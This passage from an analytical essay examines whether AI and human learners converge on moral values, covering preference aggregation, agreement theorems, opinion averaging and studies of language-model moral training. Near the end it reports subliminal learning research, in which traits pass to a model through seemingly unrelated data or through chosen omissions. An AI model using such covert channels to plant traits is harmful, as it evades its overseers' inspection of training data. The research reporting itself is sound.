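Between these extremes, the result depends on how often people compare each pair. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when no set of scores fits everyone's choices, training finds the closest fit, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence and weighted by how often each pair appears. In the shoplifting example, if the other two pairs appear equally often, B comes first when fewer than half of the comparisons are between A and B, and A comes first when more than half are. As with the mix of harm and promise cases, more data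 would not remove the disagreement between two learners whose data fall on opposite sides of this threshold.

The ranking a learner infers from people's choices can change even when their values don't. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) estimated preferences from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions and the top answer for 136. The paper also constructs an example in which making people's choices noisier, without changing their values, reverses the order of two responses.

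An alternative called Nash learning looks for a response, or a random mixture of responses, that no rival beats on average. In the shoplifting example, A wins 60 per cent of the time against either rival, so Nash learning chooses A whatever the mix of questions, as long as people compare every pair often enough. Gölz and colleagues prove that its guarantee of reasonable average satisfaction does not depend on how developers choose the pairs. The standard method has no such guarantee.

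A different voting rule cannot recover how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, so training teaches it to mention the grant less. This saves the majority a little time but may deprive poorer students of their chance to go to college. The users' comparisons of responses would have looked the same if the majority had cared more than the minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always use such comparisons to recover the ranking of responses by average benefit.

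### When learners with different teachers would match

Two learners can have entirely different teachers and still infer the same ranking. This is most likely when both sets of teachers are large random samples from the same population. Even a modest difference between populations can lead the learners to different rankings. If 70 per cent of people in the shoplifting example ranked the options A, B, C, instead of 60 per cent, the Borda counts would be 1.4 for A and 1.3 for B. The majority view is the same in both populations, but learners taught by them would make different recommendations, one to keep quiet and the other to talk to the friend.

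The learners also need the same questions, in roughly the same proportions, and the same way of combining the answers. A learner that used Borda counts could disagree with one that used Nash learning even if they had the same data.

Finally, the learners need the same assumptions about error. One learner might treat loyalty to a friend as something people value, while another treats it as a bias that stops them doing what they think is right. The second would discount many of the choices to keep quiet. Neither could prove the other wrong from the choices alone.

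Learners that met all these conditions would agree about their teachers' values, except where the data don't determine those values. They would also share any mistake that their assumptions didn't allow them to detect. If the whole population had a bias that both learners mistook for a value, new teachers from that population would only make the learners more confident in their mistake.

### Keeping the spread of opinion

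A learner can try to represent how its teachers differ instead of merging them into one imaginary user, but it first has to find out what their disagreement consists of. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, point out that when people split evenly between two options, half may firmly prefer each option, everyone may be choosing almost at random, or nobody may have a preference and the form may have required a choice. Anonymous choices look the same in all three cases.

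Asking the same people twice distinguishes firm disagreement from random choice. If half firmly prefer each option, two different people disagree half the time, but no one disagrees with their own earlier answer. If everyone chooses at random, people disagree with their own earlier answers half the time, as often as they disagree with each other. Letting people decline to choose shows how many have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues tested these methods only on simulated data. Repeating a question does not reveal an error that people make consistently, just as rereading Beckstead's biased compass does not reveal its bias.

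Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In the shoplifting example, keeping quiet would have a 0.6 chance of the highest score and a 0.4 chance of the lowest, while talking to the friend would always score in between. A cautious learner could then choose talking to the friend because nobody ranks it last.

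One test of the method used comparisons in which some people had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The data did not record which standard each person had used. When the program learned from only one kind of judgement, the responses explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for helpfulness and 77 per cent for harmlessness. When it learned from both, the figure fell to 53 per cent, a sign that the judgements conflicted.

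Siththaranjan and colleagues also used prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard program trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25 per cent of these prompts. One version of their method, which judged each answer by the bottom of its range of scores, did so for 13 per cent. Its accuracy at recognising helpful answers to ordinary requests was only slightly lower, at 66 per cent compared with 68.

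Other methods try to identify groups of people with similar views. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes programs that infer the groups and learn a separate policy for each, but warns that choices between two options may not contain enough information to tell the groups apart. Shirali and colleagues found that knowing which pairs of answers came from the same person allows a partial correction. A learner that has everyone's group label can estimate each group's values separately and average them.

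A learner that keeps the spread of opinion still has to decide what the spread is evidence for. If it knows that 60 per cent of people think keeping quiet is right, it does not have to assign a credence of 0.6 to their being correct. Two learners with the same accurate picture of their teachers' opinions can draw opposite conclusions from it, as the truster and the sceptic did.

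## Learners that update on one another's moral opinions

Two learners that have drawn opposite conclusions from their teachers can also treat each other's conclusions as evidence. If a careful learner reports a credence of 0.9 in the duty-based theory, others may have reason to take the theory more seriously. Some theorists have argued that rational learners that exchange opinions must eventually agree.

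### Aumann's agreement theorem

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for a claim are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on. The result holds even if they have quite different evidence and never reveal any of it. If they trust each other, they can make their posteriors common knowledge by stating them.

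The proof considers all the possibilities consistent with the learners' common knowledge. Suppose it is common knowledge that the first learner's credence in a theory is 0.7. Its credence in the theory must then be 0.7 in every one of those possibilities, whatever evidence it would have in each, so the average over them is also 0.7. This average is the prior credence in the theory given that one of those possibilities is true. By the same reasoning, the second learner's posterior also equals this prior credence. Since the learners have the same prior, their posteriors must be equal.

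In Aumann's example, two people start out thinking that every possible bias of a coin is equally probable. Each tosses it once in private, and one gets heads and the other tails. Their credences that the next toss will land heads are then 2/3 and 1/3, respectively. When they exchange these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both change their credence to 1/2.

### Reaching agreement by exchanging numbers

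*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) studies learners who take turns stating their credences and revising them. It proves that the learners will eventually agree, though this can take several rounds, if they have a common prior and each could have received only finitely many different bodies of evidence.

An example of Aumann's can show how this works. Two learners have each put a question to a different adviser and heard yes or no. They agree that there are four equally probable possibilities:

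| Possibility | True theory | First learner hears | Second learner hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Duty-based theory | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Utilitarianism | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Utilitarianism | No | Yes |
| 4 | Duty-based theory | No | No |

If both learners hear "yes", the first is left with possibilities 1 and 2, so its credence in the duty-based theory is 1/2. The second is left with possibilities 1, 2 and 3, so its credence is 1/3.

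1. The first learner states 1/2. This tells the second nothing, because the first would have said 1/2 after either answer.
2. The second states 1/3. Both now know that possibility 4 is false, since the second would otherwise have been certain of the duty-based theory.
3. The first states 1/2 again. If it had heard no, only possibility 3 would have remained and its credence would have fallen to 0. The second can therefore rule out possibility 3, and it moves to 1/2.

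The first learner gave the same figure twice, but only the second statement was informative. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that learners can repeat the same conflicting credences for any number of rounds before they suddenly agree.

Learners who agree in this way may still know less than they would if they had shared their evidence. Suppose a theory is true if and only if two advisers gave the same answer, and each learner has heard one of them. If each adviser was equally likely to say yes or no, both learners state a credence of 1/2 and neither revises it, although they would have learned whether the theory is true by comparing the answers. According to Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, such cases are rare. With most priors, different evidence leads to different credences, so learners can infer one another's evidence from the credences they state.

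### What the common prior contributes

Moral learners may lack the common prior that Aumann's proof assumes. If their priors differ, the proof yields two credences, one from each prior, which need not be equal. Suppose the doubter and the supporter start with credences of 0.1 and 0.9 in the duty-based theory, have seen no evidence, and know this about each other. Their credences can be common knowledge and still differ, because neither has any information to give the other.

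An honest exchange of opinions can even widen the gap. Suppose the doubter privately receives evidence that triples the odds on the duty-based theory, raising their credence from 0.1 to 0.25, and the supporter receives independent evidence that divides the odds by three, lowering theirs from 0.9 to 0.75. If they know each other's priors and use the same likelihoods, each can work out from the other's reported credence how strong the other's evidence was. The two pieces of evidence cancel out, so the learners return to 0.1 and 0.9.

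In the adviser example, a common prior in Aumann's sense also has to give a probability to every combination of theory and answers, so it fixes the likelihoods as well as the credences in the theories. The truster and the sceptic both started with a credence of 0.5 in the duty-based theory, but they did not have a common prior because they disagreed about how people would judge if utilitarianism were true.

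The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different credences. If he is right, rational moral learners would share a prior. Aumann notes that his own theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions often continue to disagree, though they may do so because they suspect each other of bias. He adds that reconciling credences makes sense when people are implicitly exchanging information, but not when their priors differ innately.

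### Averaging until everyone agrees

To use Bayes' rule on other people's opinions, a learner needs to know how probable each possible report would be under each theory. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) calls this unrealistic. A popular shortcut is for each learner to take a weighted average of everyone's credences. The statistician Morris DeGroot studied repeated averaging in 1974, and the philosophers Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner later proposed that a group should average until it reaches a consensus, which would represent the group's opinion.

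Suppose that in each round the doubter weights its own credence at 0.7 and the supporter's at 0.3, while the supporter weights its own at 0.9 and the doubter's at 0.1.

| Round | Doubter | Supporter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.340 | 0.820 | 0.480 |
| 2 | 0.484 | 0.772 | 0.288 |
| Limit | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 |

The gap shrinks by 40 per cent each round. The doubter always moves three times as far as the supporter, so it covers three quarters of the original gap. In general, if the doubter gives the supporter's credence a weight of *a* and the supporter gives the doubter's a weight of *b*, then

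consensus = (*b* × doubter's starting credence + *a* × supporter's starting credence) ÷ (*a* + *b*)

If the learners swapped these two weights, they would agree on 0.3 instead of 0.7. The formula contains only starting credences and weights, so the learners would reach the same consensus whichever theory was true. They are guaranteed to agree if at least one learner gives the other some weight and neither completely ignores its own opinion.

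Averaging also handles evidence badly. If both people in Aumann's coin example had tossed heads, each would have a credence of 2/3 in heads on the next toss, and averaging would leave them there, although two heads together justify a credence of 3/4. The result also depends on whether people average before or after seeing new evidence. If the doubter and the supporter move to the midpoint of 0.5 and then see evidence that triples the odds, they end at 0.75, but they end at 0.61 if they see the evidence first.

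In *A computer simulation of the argument from disagreement*, Gustafsson and Peterson (2012) tested whether persistent moral disagreement is a sign that moral facts do not influence our opinions. They built on a model by Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause in which people average their opinions only with those close to their own. Without any outside influence, learners who start at 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 could settle into two camps, at 0.15 and 0.85. Gustafsson and Peterson found that even a slight influence from moral facts would quickly produce consensus.

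This supports the sceptical argument only if moral facts would move everyone's opinions in the same direction. The truster and the sceptic move in opposite directions when they see the same judgements. De Langhe (2013) extended the Hegselmann–Krause model to learners who may process evidence by different standards, and found that this possibility makes consensus a less valuable guide to truth and splitting the difference suboptimal.

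### Peterson's moral convergence thesis

In *Depolarization* (2023), a chapter of his book *Ethics in the Gray Area*, Martin Peterson defends a much more hopeful claim, that all rational moral peers who accept the axioms of probability will adopt the same opinions with the same credence, whatever opinions they start with. Moral peers have access to the same information and are equally likely to evaluate a moral claim correctly, though Peterson leaves open what "correctly" means.

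The axioms require that no credence is negative, that logical truths have a credence of 1, and that the credence that one of two incompatible claims is true equals the sum of the credences in each. The doubter and the supporter can satisfy all three forever while staying at 0.1 and 0.9, because they restrict a learner's credences at a given time but do not specify how to respond to a peer. Bayes' rule does, though the response depends on the likelihoods. *The Epistemology of Disagreement* argues that a Bayesian should move towards a disagreeing peer in some cases and stand firm in others.

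Adding a definition of a peer to the axioms does not remove the need for a common prior. Suppose two peers consider a moral claim independently, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right, and reach opposite verdicts. The probability of this pair of verdicts is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 whether the claim is true or false, so the pair is not evidence either way. Each peer should return to the credence it had before either of them considered the claim. They will then agree only if those credences were the same.

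Peers would agree immediately if they used a rule that Easwaran and colleagues call Upco (short for "updating on the credences of others"). When two peers have credences *p* and *q* in a claim, both adopt

*pq* ÷ (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))

When two peers update on each other's credences using Upco, credences of 0.1 and 0.9 become 0.5, and credences of 0.7 and 0.8 become 0.90. The second result is higher than either peer's credence was, which makes sense if each had separate evidence for the claim. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) explains that, for opinions about objective chances, Upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own.

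Upco, a heuristic from Easwaran and colleagues, matches Bayes' rule only for certain likelihoods. In the simplest case, a learner treats the other's credence as if it had started at 0.5 and moved only because of new evidence. A doubter and a supporter would therefore mistake each other's priors for evidence. Two learners taught by the same person, each with a credence of 0.7, would both rise to 0.84 because they would count the same teaching twice. Easwaran and colleagues modify the rule to allow for shared background knowledge.

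Peterson's thesis therefore needs a stronger premise than the axioms, such as a common prior or a duty to use a rule like Upco. He acknowledges that his general argument has limitations and explores them in simulations.

His chapter also assumes what Peterson calls the gradualist hypothesis, that some acts are somewhat right and somewhat wrong. People on opposite sides of a dispute such as abortion could then agree on an intermediate verdict, like the one held by the "confident grays" who helped groups reach consensus in Navajas and colleagues' debates. But a degree of wrongness, like the ratings in those debates, is not a credence.

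### Recognising a moral peer

A learner also has to decide who its peers are. To judge whether someone is reliable about morality, it would normally check their answers to other moral questions, but it can only check them against its own. A utilitarian and a Kantian may therefore each conclude that the other gets too many questions wrong to be a peer, in which case neither would have to revise its opinion in response to the other's.

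McGrath observes that opponents on abortion usually agree about slavery and cruelty. This offers a partial reply, because it gives them some shared ground on which to test each other. Suppose two people answer 100 moral questions. They agree on all 80 easy ones but on only 5 of the 20 hard ones, where their theories tend to conflict. Their rate of agreement is 85 per cent overall but 25 per cent on the hard questions. Each could reasonably treat the other as a peer about morality in general but not about the questions that divide them.

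The dispute over peers also matters for moral scepticism. Vavova (2014) examines the argument that, because we should suspend judgement when we disagree with peers and such disagreement is common in ethics, we should be agnostic about much of morality. This argument fails if moral opponents are rarely peers, but so does any argument that opponents must converge because they are peers. Some philosophers also deny that peers must give way at all. *How Rational Level-Splitting Beliefs Can Help You Respond to Moral Disagreement* argues that people can keep their opinion when they disagree with a moral peer and still show intellectual humility.

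Learners may do better to discuss the beliefs that connect their evidence to their conclusions. The truster and the sceptic, for example, could discuss why people recoil from pushing the man. *Change my view* (2026) shows formally that bringing such beliefs closer together can reduce disagreement about the conclusion. It also analyses 3,051 debates on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and the results fit this account better than the idea that more evidence is always better. The debates are observational data, so they cannot establish that aligning these beliefs caused people to change their minds.

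### Language models discussing dilemmas in groups

Discussion can also move opinions in ways that none of these rules would predict. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave moral dilemmas to six language models: GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. Each model first worked alone. Then two or three copies of it discussed each dilemma for six rounds and tried to reach a shared judgement. Every copy rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable the harmful but beneficial act was, and gave a private final rating after the discussion.

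Groups were more accepting than individuals of direct personal harm, such as pushing one person to save five. For these dilemmas, being in a group multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by about 1.8. Pairs and groups of three did not differ significantly. Acceptance did not change significantly for impersonal dilemmas, such as diverting a danger with a switch.

All six models shifted in the same direction on personal dilemmas, but by different amounts. The odds rose by a factor of about 5.2 for Gemma 3, 3.4 for Qwen3 and 1.8 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's shift was significant only in groups of three. Two models could therefore disagree more after group discussion than before it. The experiment did not test discussions between different models.

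Simple averaging cannot explain the shift, because it would leave the mean of the copies' individual ratings unchanged. The copies had all received the same training, so they had no separate evidence about morality to share. Keshmirian and colleagues note that human groups show a similar shift, which earlier research attributes to greater sensitivity to consequences. The cause in language models is less clear. The combined results for all the models show groups becoming more impartial, but most of the estimates for individual models show them becoming less impartial.

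### Models trained on each other's text

Language models that never converse can still influence one another through training data. Developers train new models largely on internet text, some of which other models wrote. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) cites an estimate that AI now generates up to 40 per cent of the content on popular sites such as Quora. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) describes a growing mixture of human and AI text in training data.

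If models learn to express moral opinions about as often as those opinions appear in their training text, training them on one another's output works like DeGroot's averaging. Suppose one company's model condemns white lies 90 per cent of the time and another's does so 30 per cent of the time. Each company trains its next model on text that is 60 per cent from its own previous model and 40 per cent from its rival's. The new models condemn white lies 66 and 54 per cent of the time, and later generations trained the same way approach 60 per cent, the average of the original figures.

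But if human text makes up half of each company's training data, with 30 per cent from the company's own previous model and 20 per cent from its rival's, the original models' opinions gradually stop mattering. When both companies use human text that condemns white lies 70 per cent of the time, both models come to condemn them at close to that rate. In this respect human text resembles the moral facts in Gustafsson and Peterson's simulation, but it pulls models towards what people write, which may be wrong.

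Suppose instead that the companies use different human text, and that one company's text condemns white lies 80 per cent of the time and the other's 60 per cent. If neither used the other's output, their models would eventually differ by 20 percentage points. With the mixture above, they would settle about 11 points apart. Nearly half of the disagreement would disappear even though neither company had better moral evidence, and each model would pick up some of the other's errors.

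Actual training is more complicated because developers also adjust their models after training them on text, which could restore differences or remove more of them. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* cites theoretical work finding that models trained entirely on AI-generated text can deteriorate and produce less varied output. If the same happened to moral opinions, minority views could disappear from the models' output, whereas averaging would preserve their share. The evidence so far concerns AI-generated text in general, so it does not show how much of the moral agreement between current models comes from this process.

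## Experiments that vary an AI system's starting point or its moral training

Researchers can retrain a language model from a different starting point, or from the same starting point with a different teacher, and compare the results, which nobody can do with a person. But they can learn about moral credences from such a comparison only if the model handles evidence roughly as Bayes' rule requires and its moral views are steady enough to measure.

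### How Bayesian language models are

In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tested models on recommending flights. In each of five rounds, a model sees three flights that differ in price, duration, stops and departure time, recommends one, and then learns which one the user prefers. An ideal Bayesian program can use the user's choices to calculate the probability of each possible set of preferences.

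The study compared three versions of Google's Gemma 2. The first had no training on the task. The other two were fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller set of examples), one on the flights users actually preferred and the other on the ideal program's recommendations, which are sometimes wrong because the program is still uncertain. The first version matched the ideal program about a third of the time, no better than chance. The version trained on users' actual preferences matched it 69 per cent of the time, and the version trained on the program's recommendations matched it 84 per cent of the time. Training on well-reasoned but sometimes mistaken recommendations therefore taught the model Bayesian reasoning better than training on the correct answers did.

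Tsvilodub and colleagues also estimated each model's beliefs about the user from its internal activity, then altered that activity to see whether the recommendations changed to match. They did so with 77 per cent accuracy in the model trained on the ideal program, but only 52 per cent, close to chance, in the model trained on true answers. Using the first model's decoded beliefs in an exact calculation of the best flight raised agreement with the ideal program only from 84 to 86 per cent, so most of that model's remaining errors came from imperfect beliefs rather than from how it used them. Tsvilodub and colleagues still conclude that the model is not a genuine Bayesian decision maker.

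Their method needs a program that can calculate the correct posterior. In the flight task this is easy, because the list of possible preferences is fixed and users always choose the flight that suits them best. To build such a program for moral theories, someone would first have to settle the likelihoods that the truster and the sceptic disagree about.

### Whether a model's moral views are steady enough to compare

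If a model contradicts itself about morality, it has no settled credences to compare with another model's. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, looked for contradictions in three fairly small models. They wrote nine prompts for each of four scenarios, three each in the style of deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. They then translated the answers into logical statements and counted the conflicting pairs within each set of three. Averaged over the models, the share of pairs that conflicted ranged from 0 to 78 per cent. The highest figure, 7 pairs out of 9, came from deontological prompts about lying to a mother with dementia who keeps asking for her dead husband.

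These figures probably overstate the inconsistency. One prompt describes the lie as violating the duty to tell the truth, while another describes telling the truth as putting a rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. A Llama model hedged on both, with some sympathy for the lie each time. Nokhiz and colleagues count the two answers as conflicting because one bases the right choice on motives and consequences, and the other on weighing honesty against harm. The reasons differ, but the verdicts aren't clearly opposite.

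Larger models seem to give steadier verdicts. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten scenarios in two wordings each. Every model gave the same verdict on both wordings for at least nine of the ten. Madur also asked the models to name the ethical framework behind each verdict, across 100 scenarios. Switching on a model's reasoning mode changed its verdict in 1 to 9 per cent of scenarios, depending on the model, and the framework it named in 9 to 19 per cent. A model's verdicts may therefore be more reliable to compare than the frameworks it names.

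Making a model's moral verdicts more consistent in one respect may not make them more consistent in another. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained on moral arguments with its own scores as the reward. After training, reversing the order of two options flipped the model's verdict in 6.6 per cent of ambiguous cases, down from 14.3. But when each side of a conflict gave its own account, the model still sided with whoever was speaking in 44 per cent of cases, compared with 45.3 before. Putting four carefully chosen examples in the prompt worked better than training, reducing the two figures to 2.1 and 26.8 per cent. An estimate of a model's moral credences could therefore depend heavily on the prompt used to obtain it.

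### Models that differ only in their random seed

The smallest change to a model's starting point is a new random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, such as the network's initial settings. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, studied five sizes of the Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (adjustable numbers), with five seeds for each size. At many points in training, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities that two models of the same size gave to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and averaged it over 4,662 positions in ordinary text. A lower average means that the two models' predictions are more alike.

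The models went through four phases:

1. Until about step 16 of training, all of them gave nearly equal probability to every token, so their similarity hardly changed.
2. From step 16 to 256 they quickly became more alike, as they learned how common each token is.
3. From step 256 to about 2,000 they quickly grew apart, as they began to use the preceding text.
4. From then until step 128,000, the last point the study examined, the larger models slowly became more alike again. The smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

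The models' predictions of real text improved throughout, even while they were diverging from each other. This is possible because models can be partly right in different ways. If a word's true probability is 0.5, two models that both assign it 0.1 agree exactly, while two that assign it 0.3 and 0.7 disagree but are both closer to the truth.

Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain size to learn stable probabilities. Models that predicted text perfectly would all assign the same probabilities, and larger models can come closer to this. A small model can only approximate it, and different seeds may lead to different approximations, much as separate samples led learners to different theories when the theories were equally wrong. The final phase also began at about the time the models developed induction heads, parts of a network that find an earlier pattern in the text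 and continue it. Induction heads may help to stabilise training, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

Agreement on next words implies little about moral credences. Suppose two models both predict that the sentence "Lying to a dying friend is" will continue with "wrong" 60 per cent of the time and "kind" 40 per cent. They make the same prediction about what people write, but each could have any credence in the duty-based theory. The average may also overstate how far the models agree on moral language. Their predictions converged well on words such as "the" and "of" but less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and their predictions of rare tokens were further apart at the end of training than at the beginning.

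Changing the seed also does not give models different moral priors. The doubter and the supporter began with opposite moral opinions, but an untrained network gives every token nearly the same probability and so has no moral opinions. The experiment shows that models trained on the same data can diverge for a while by chance, and that small models can diverge permanently. It does not test whether shared evidence can overcome an initial moral disagreement.

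### Whether capable models share one representation of the world

In 2024, researchers at MIT proposed a more ambitious idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that capable models come to resemble one another even if they have different designs and learn from different kinds of data. A neural network represents each input as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space. If a language model and an image model both place dogs near wolves and far from bridges, their representations are similar in this respect. The researchers found that representations became more similar as models became more capable, and suggested that the models were converging on a shared picture of reality.

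Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that two features of larger models inflate the similarity scores:

- **Width.** Larger models use longer lists of numbers. For several popular measures, the score that two unrelated models get by chance grows roughly in proportion to the length of the list divided by the number of inputs.
- **Depth.** Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks allow 2,304, so the deeper pair has more chances of a lucky match.

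In EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), Brbić asks why a measure should find any similarity between two random networks that have never seen data.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle one model's points, so that its point for a dog might be paired with the other model's point for a bridge. They recalculate the score many times and count only the similarity that exceeds what shuffling produces. If the original score was the best match among many layers, they also take the best match from the shuffled data. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of points disappeared. The models still agreed on which inputs are one another's nearest neighbours, though not on how far apart they are. Size alone is unlikely to explain this agreement, because with 1,000 inputs and ten neighbours each, unrelated models would share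 only about 1 per cent of their neighbours by chance.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the two sides measured different things. The original hypothesis requires agreement by one of the strictest standards, but the evidence for it comes from shared neighbours, one of the weakest. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the philosophical objection that, without a better account of what a representation is about, the measured similarity could be a spurious correlation.

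Even the original hypothesis would not imply that models share moral credences. A utilitarian and a Kantian can both group white lies with flattery and murder with assassination, and still disagree about when lying is wrong. Models that group cases in the same way might be more likely to extend a verdict to the same new cases, which would help them draw similar lessons from shared evidence. But the studies compared representations in general and did not test moral judgements.

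### Training one model on different ethical outlooks

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, kept the starting point fixed and varied the teacher. They first trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, only to be helpful. They wrote four "constitutions", or sets of principles. One each was based on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and the fourth required the model to serve humans and accept their authority. A much larger model used each constitution to criticise and rewrite answers to the same requests, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of the helpful-only Mistral on each set.

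Each copy learned from 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary requests and half harmful ones. In the broad version, the harmful requests covered many subjects, such as weapons, cybercrime and misinformation. In the narrow versions, they were all about harassment or all about illegal acts. The experiment then tested whether each copy would endorse 360 statements, such as "I have a duty to follow certain moral rules". The statements were divided equally among utilitarian, deontological, virtue-ethical and deferential attitudes.

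Consequentialist training made the model more utilitarian and less deontological, and deontological training did the reverse. Even narrow training on examples about harassment or crime changed what the model said about ethics in general in these ways. The effect of virtue-ethics training is harder to interpret because the original model already agreed with most virtue-ethical statements. The deferential constitution had the least clear effect, partly because the model with broad deferential training hedged so often.

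Most of the harmful requests were ones that any of these theories would tell a model to refuse. The copies therefore learned to endorse different theories from examples with largely the same verdicts, presumably because the rewritten answers gave different reasons or used different language. This experiment suggests that explanations can move a model towards one of several theories that agree on every case, which verdicts alone cannot do. It also shows that models can endorse different theories and still behave similarly, since all the copies gave far fewer harmful answers than the original, whichever constitution was used in their training.

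A model can endorse a statement without having a high credence in it, though. Del Pinal and colleagues interpret their results using the persona selection model, according to which a language model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text and fine-tuning selects one of them. If that is right, the consequentialist copy may have become more likely to play a utilitarian without becoming more confident that utilitarianism is true.

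### Which stage of training fixes a model's values

Developers usually train a language model in several stages. It first learns to predict a huge body of text (pretraining), then to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then to favour the answers people prefer (preference training). A teacher's influence may depend on the stage at which the model learns from it.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed Llama and Qwen models through the last two stages of training. They repeatedly asked each model 550 questions on 11 subjects, including abortion and immigration, and classified its answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning had a large and rapid effect. When a Llama model learned from WildChat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot, the share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the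 first tenth of training. When the same model learned from Alpaca, which contains artificial instructions and answers, the neutral share rose by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15. Neither data set was meant to teach moral or political views, but 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 per cent of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

Preference training on two standard data sets usually changed these views much less, though one method raised support for climate action by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in these data sets mostly expressed similar values and differed in style, so they made a new data set in which the two answers took opposite sides. Even then, the result depended on the training method. When the preferred answers supported immigration, one method raised the model's support by 53 points,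 another by 15, and a third not at all. The third method penalises a model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. Two models with the same starting point and the same evidence can therefore end up with different views if they update by different rules.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines the influence of pretraining, which Bhatia and colleagues did not. It studies reward models, which score answers during preference training and are themselves built from existing language models. Christian and colleagues built one from Llama and one from Gemma, trained both on the same preference data in the same way, and used them to score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and Gemma-based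 models to words about love and relationships. The original language models showed the same difference, both before and after their developers trained them to follow instructions.

With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two reward models narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped closing. With roughly 100,000 or more comparisons from another data set, most of the gap disappeared, but reward models based on Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000. Another research group's Llama and Gemma models differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because the group's method deliberately preserved more of the original model.

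This experiment is the closest of these to the case of the doubter and the supporter, since the models started with different values and learned from the same data. A lasting gap between the models does not by itself show that they departed from Bayes' rule. If the preferred and rejected answers differ mainly in style, as Bhatia and colleagues found for other data sets, comparing them gives little evidence about whether freedom matters more than love, and a Bayesian learner would also keep most of its prior.

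### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Models can also pick up values from seemingly unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which researchers instructed a model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a second model on those numbers, and it sometimes showed a preference for cats too.

Early results suggested that this subliminal learning works only between models with the same base model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not pass between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found a similar limit for a skill. A Qwen model became better at counting letters after training on answers to unrelated requests from a copy that was good at it, but a Nemotron model trained on such answers scored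 9.5 per cent, against 9.3 for a comparison model.

A shared origin now seems helpful but not necessary for transfer. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the models' initial settings, training text, training order, size and design, and found that transfer did not require any of these to be the same. It studied models fresh from pretraining instead of finished chatbots, which may partly explain the different result.

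Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher. They trained models on random numbers and changed the models' favourite animal by choosing which numbers to leave out. The best numbers to leave out varied between models, and even between versions of one model with different seeds or orders of training. This preliminary finding suggests that identical data can change nearly identical models in different ways.

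These experiments mostly concern animals and simple skills, so they do not show that moral theories spread in the same way. If moral theories do, two models could share a moral view because of text that neither a utilitarian nor a Kantian would count as moral evidence. Then, even if the models had learned from different moral texts, they might not have reached their views independently.

### The comparison that is missing

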